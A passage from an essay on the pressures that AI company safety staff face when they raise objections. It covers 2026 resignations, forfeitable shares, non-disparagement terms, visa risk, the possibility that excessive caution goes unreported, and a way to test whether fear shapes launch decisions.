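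Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. These complaints are about the companies' behavior and do not show that either person feared blame for a decision.

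The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October 2026. People who leave can speak more freely and can work for governments or independent evaluators, which need their expertise. But if the most worried employees go, those who remain will agree more, and there may be no one left to object to the next draft of a safety framework. Whether leaving is the better choice depends partly on how often objections succeed, and Saunders's example is only one case.

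### What a well-paid researcher can lose

Experienced AI researchers are scarce and well paid, but they may still be afraid to raise concerns. The engineer who resigned over the insurance project told Widder and colleagues that raising a concern with a client was one of the most terrifying moments of his life, though he also said that even after the financial crash of 2008, every software developer he knew who lost a job had a new one within a week or two. The easy job market may have helped him to resign.

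Researchers at AI developers can also lose shares. Suppose one would forfeit $3 million in shares if dismissed, and pressing an objection raises the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is $150,000, even if a rival would hire them the next day at the same salary. A rival might replace the shares, but it may hesitate to hire someone accused of mishandling secrets.

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which Saunders says were worth millions of dollars. The company began to abandon these terms in 2024, after they became public. The terms would have deterred former staff from speaking about disputes, so the public record from before then is probably missing some complaints.

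The OpenAI employee who replied to the forum essay guessed that many senior colleagues no longer work for money and want to achieve something important or help shape the future. Such people could still fear losing their influence, their access to the best models or the respect of their colleagues. Some of Widder and colleagues' respondents found it harder to object because their bosses were friendly. Others mentioned work visas, since an immigrant who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country.

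Staff can dissent. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though an evaluator who wants to delay next week's launch may have to object alone.

### The people who stay quiet

Nearly all this testimony comes from people who wanted more caution. That may be because developers push their staff towards release, or because people who want more caution have more reason to speak. An employee who thinks reviewers blocked a useful model out of fear cannot name anyone who was harmed, and journalists would probably be less interested in that complaint than in a warning that a model is dangerous. If excessive caution were common inside AI developers, interviews and resignation letters might not reveal it.

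Some caution that looks defensive from outside is sincere. Saunders argues that people should impose serious risks on others only when they have overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh those risks, because some failures cannot be undone. In the second worked example, release had a benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 2. An evaluator who followed Saunders's principle might still hold that model back, without thinking about blame.

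Even honest testimony cannot show what people would have decided if they had nothing to fear. A developer could find out more by letting an outside body compare what evaluators say in a launch meeting with what they privately recorded beforehand. Some answers would differ because people had been persuaded by a good argument. But if evaluators on temporary visas, or with the most shares to lose, moved towards the majority more often than their colleagues, fear would be a more likely explanation.
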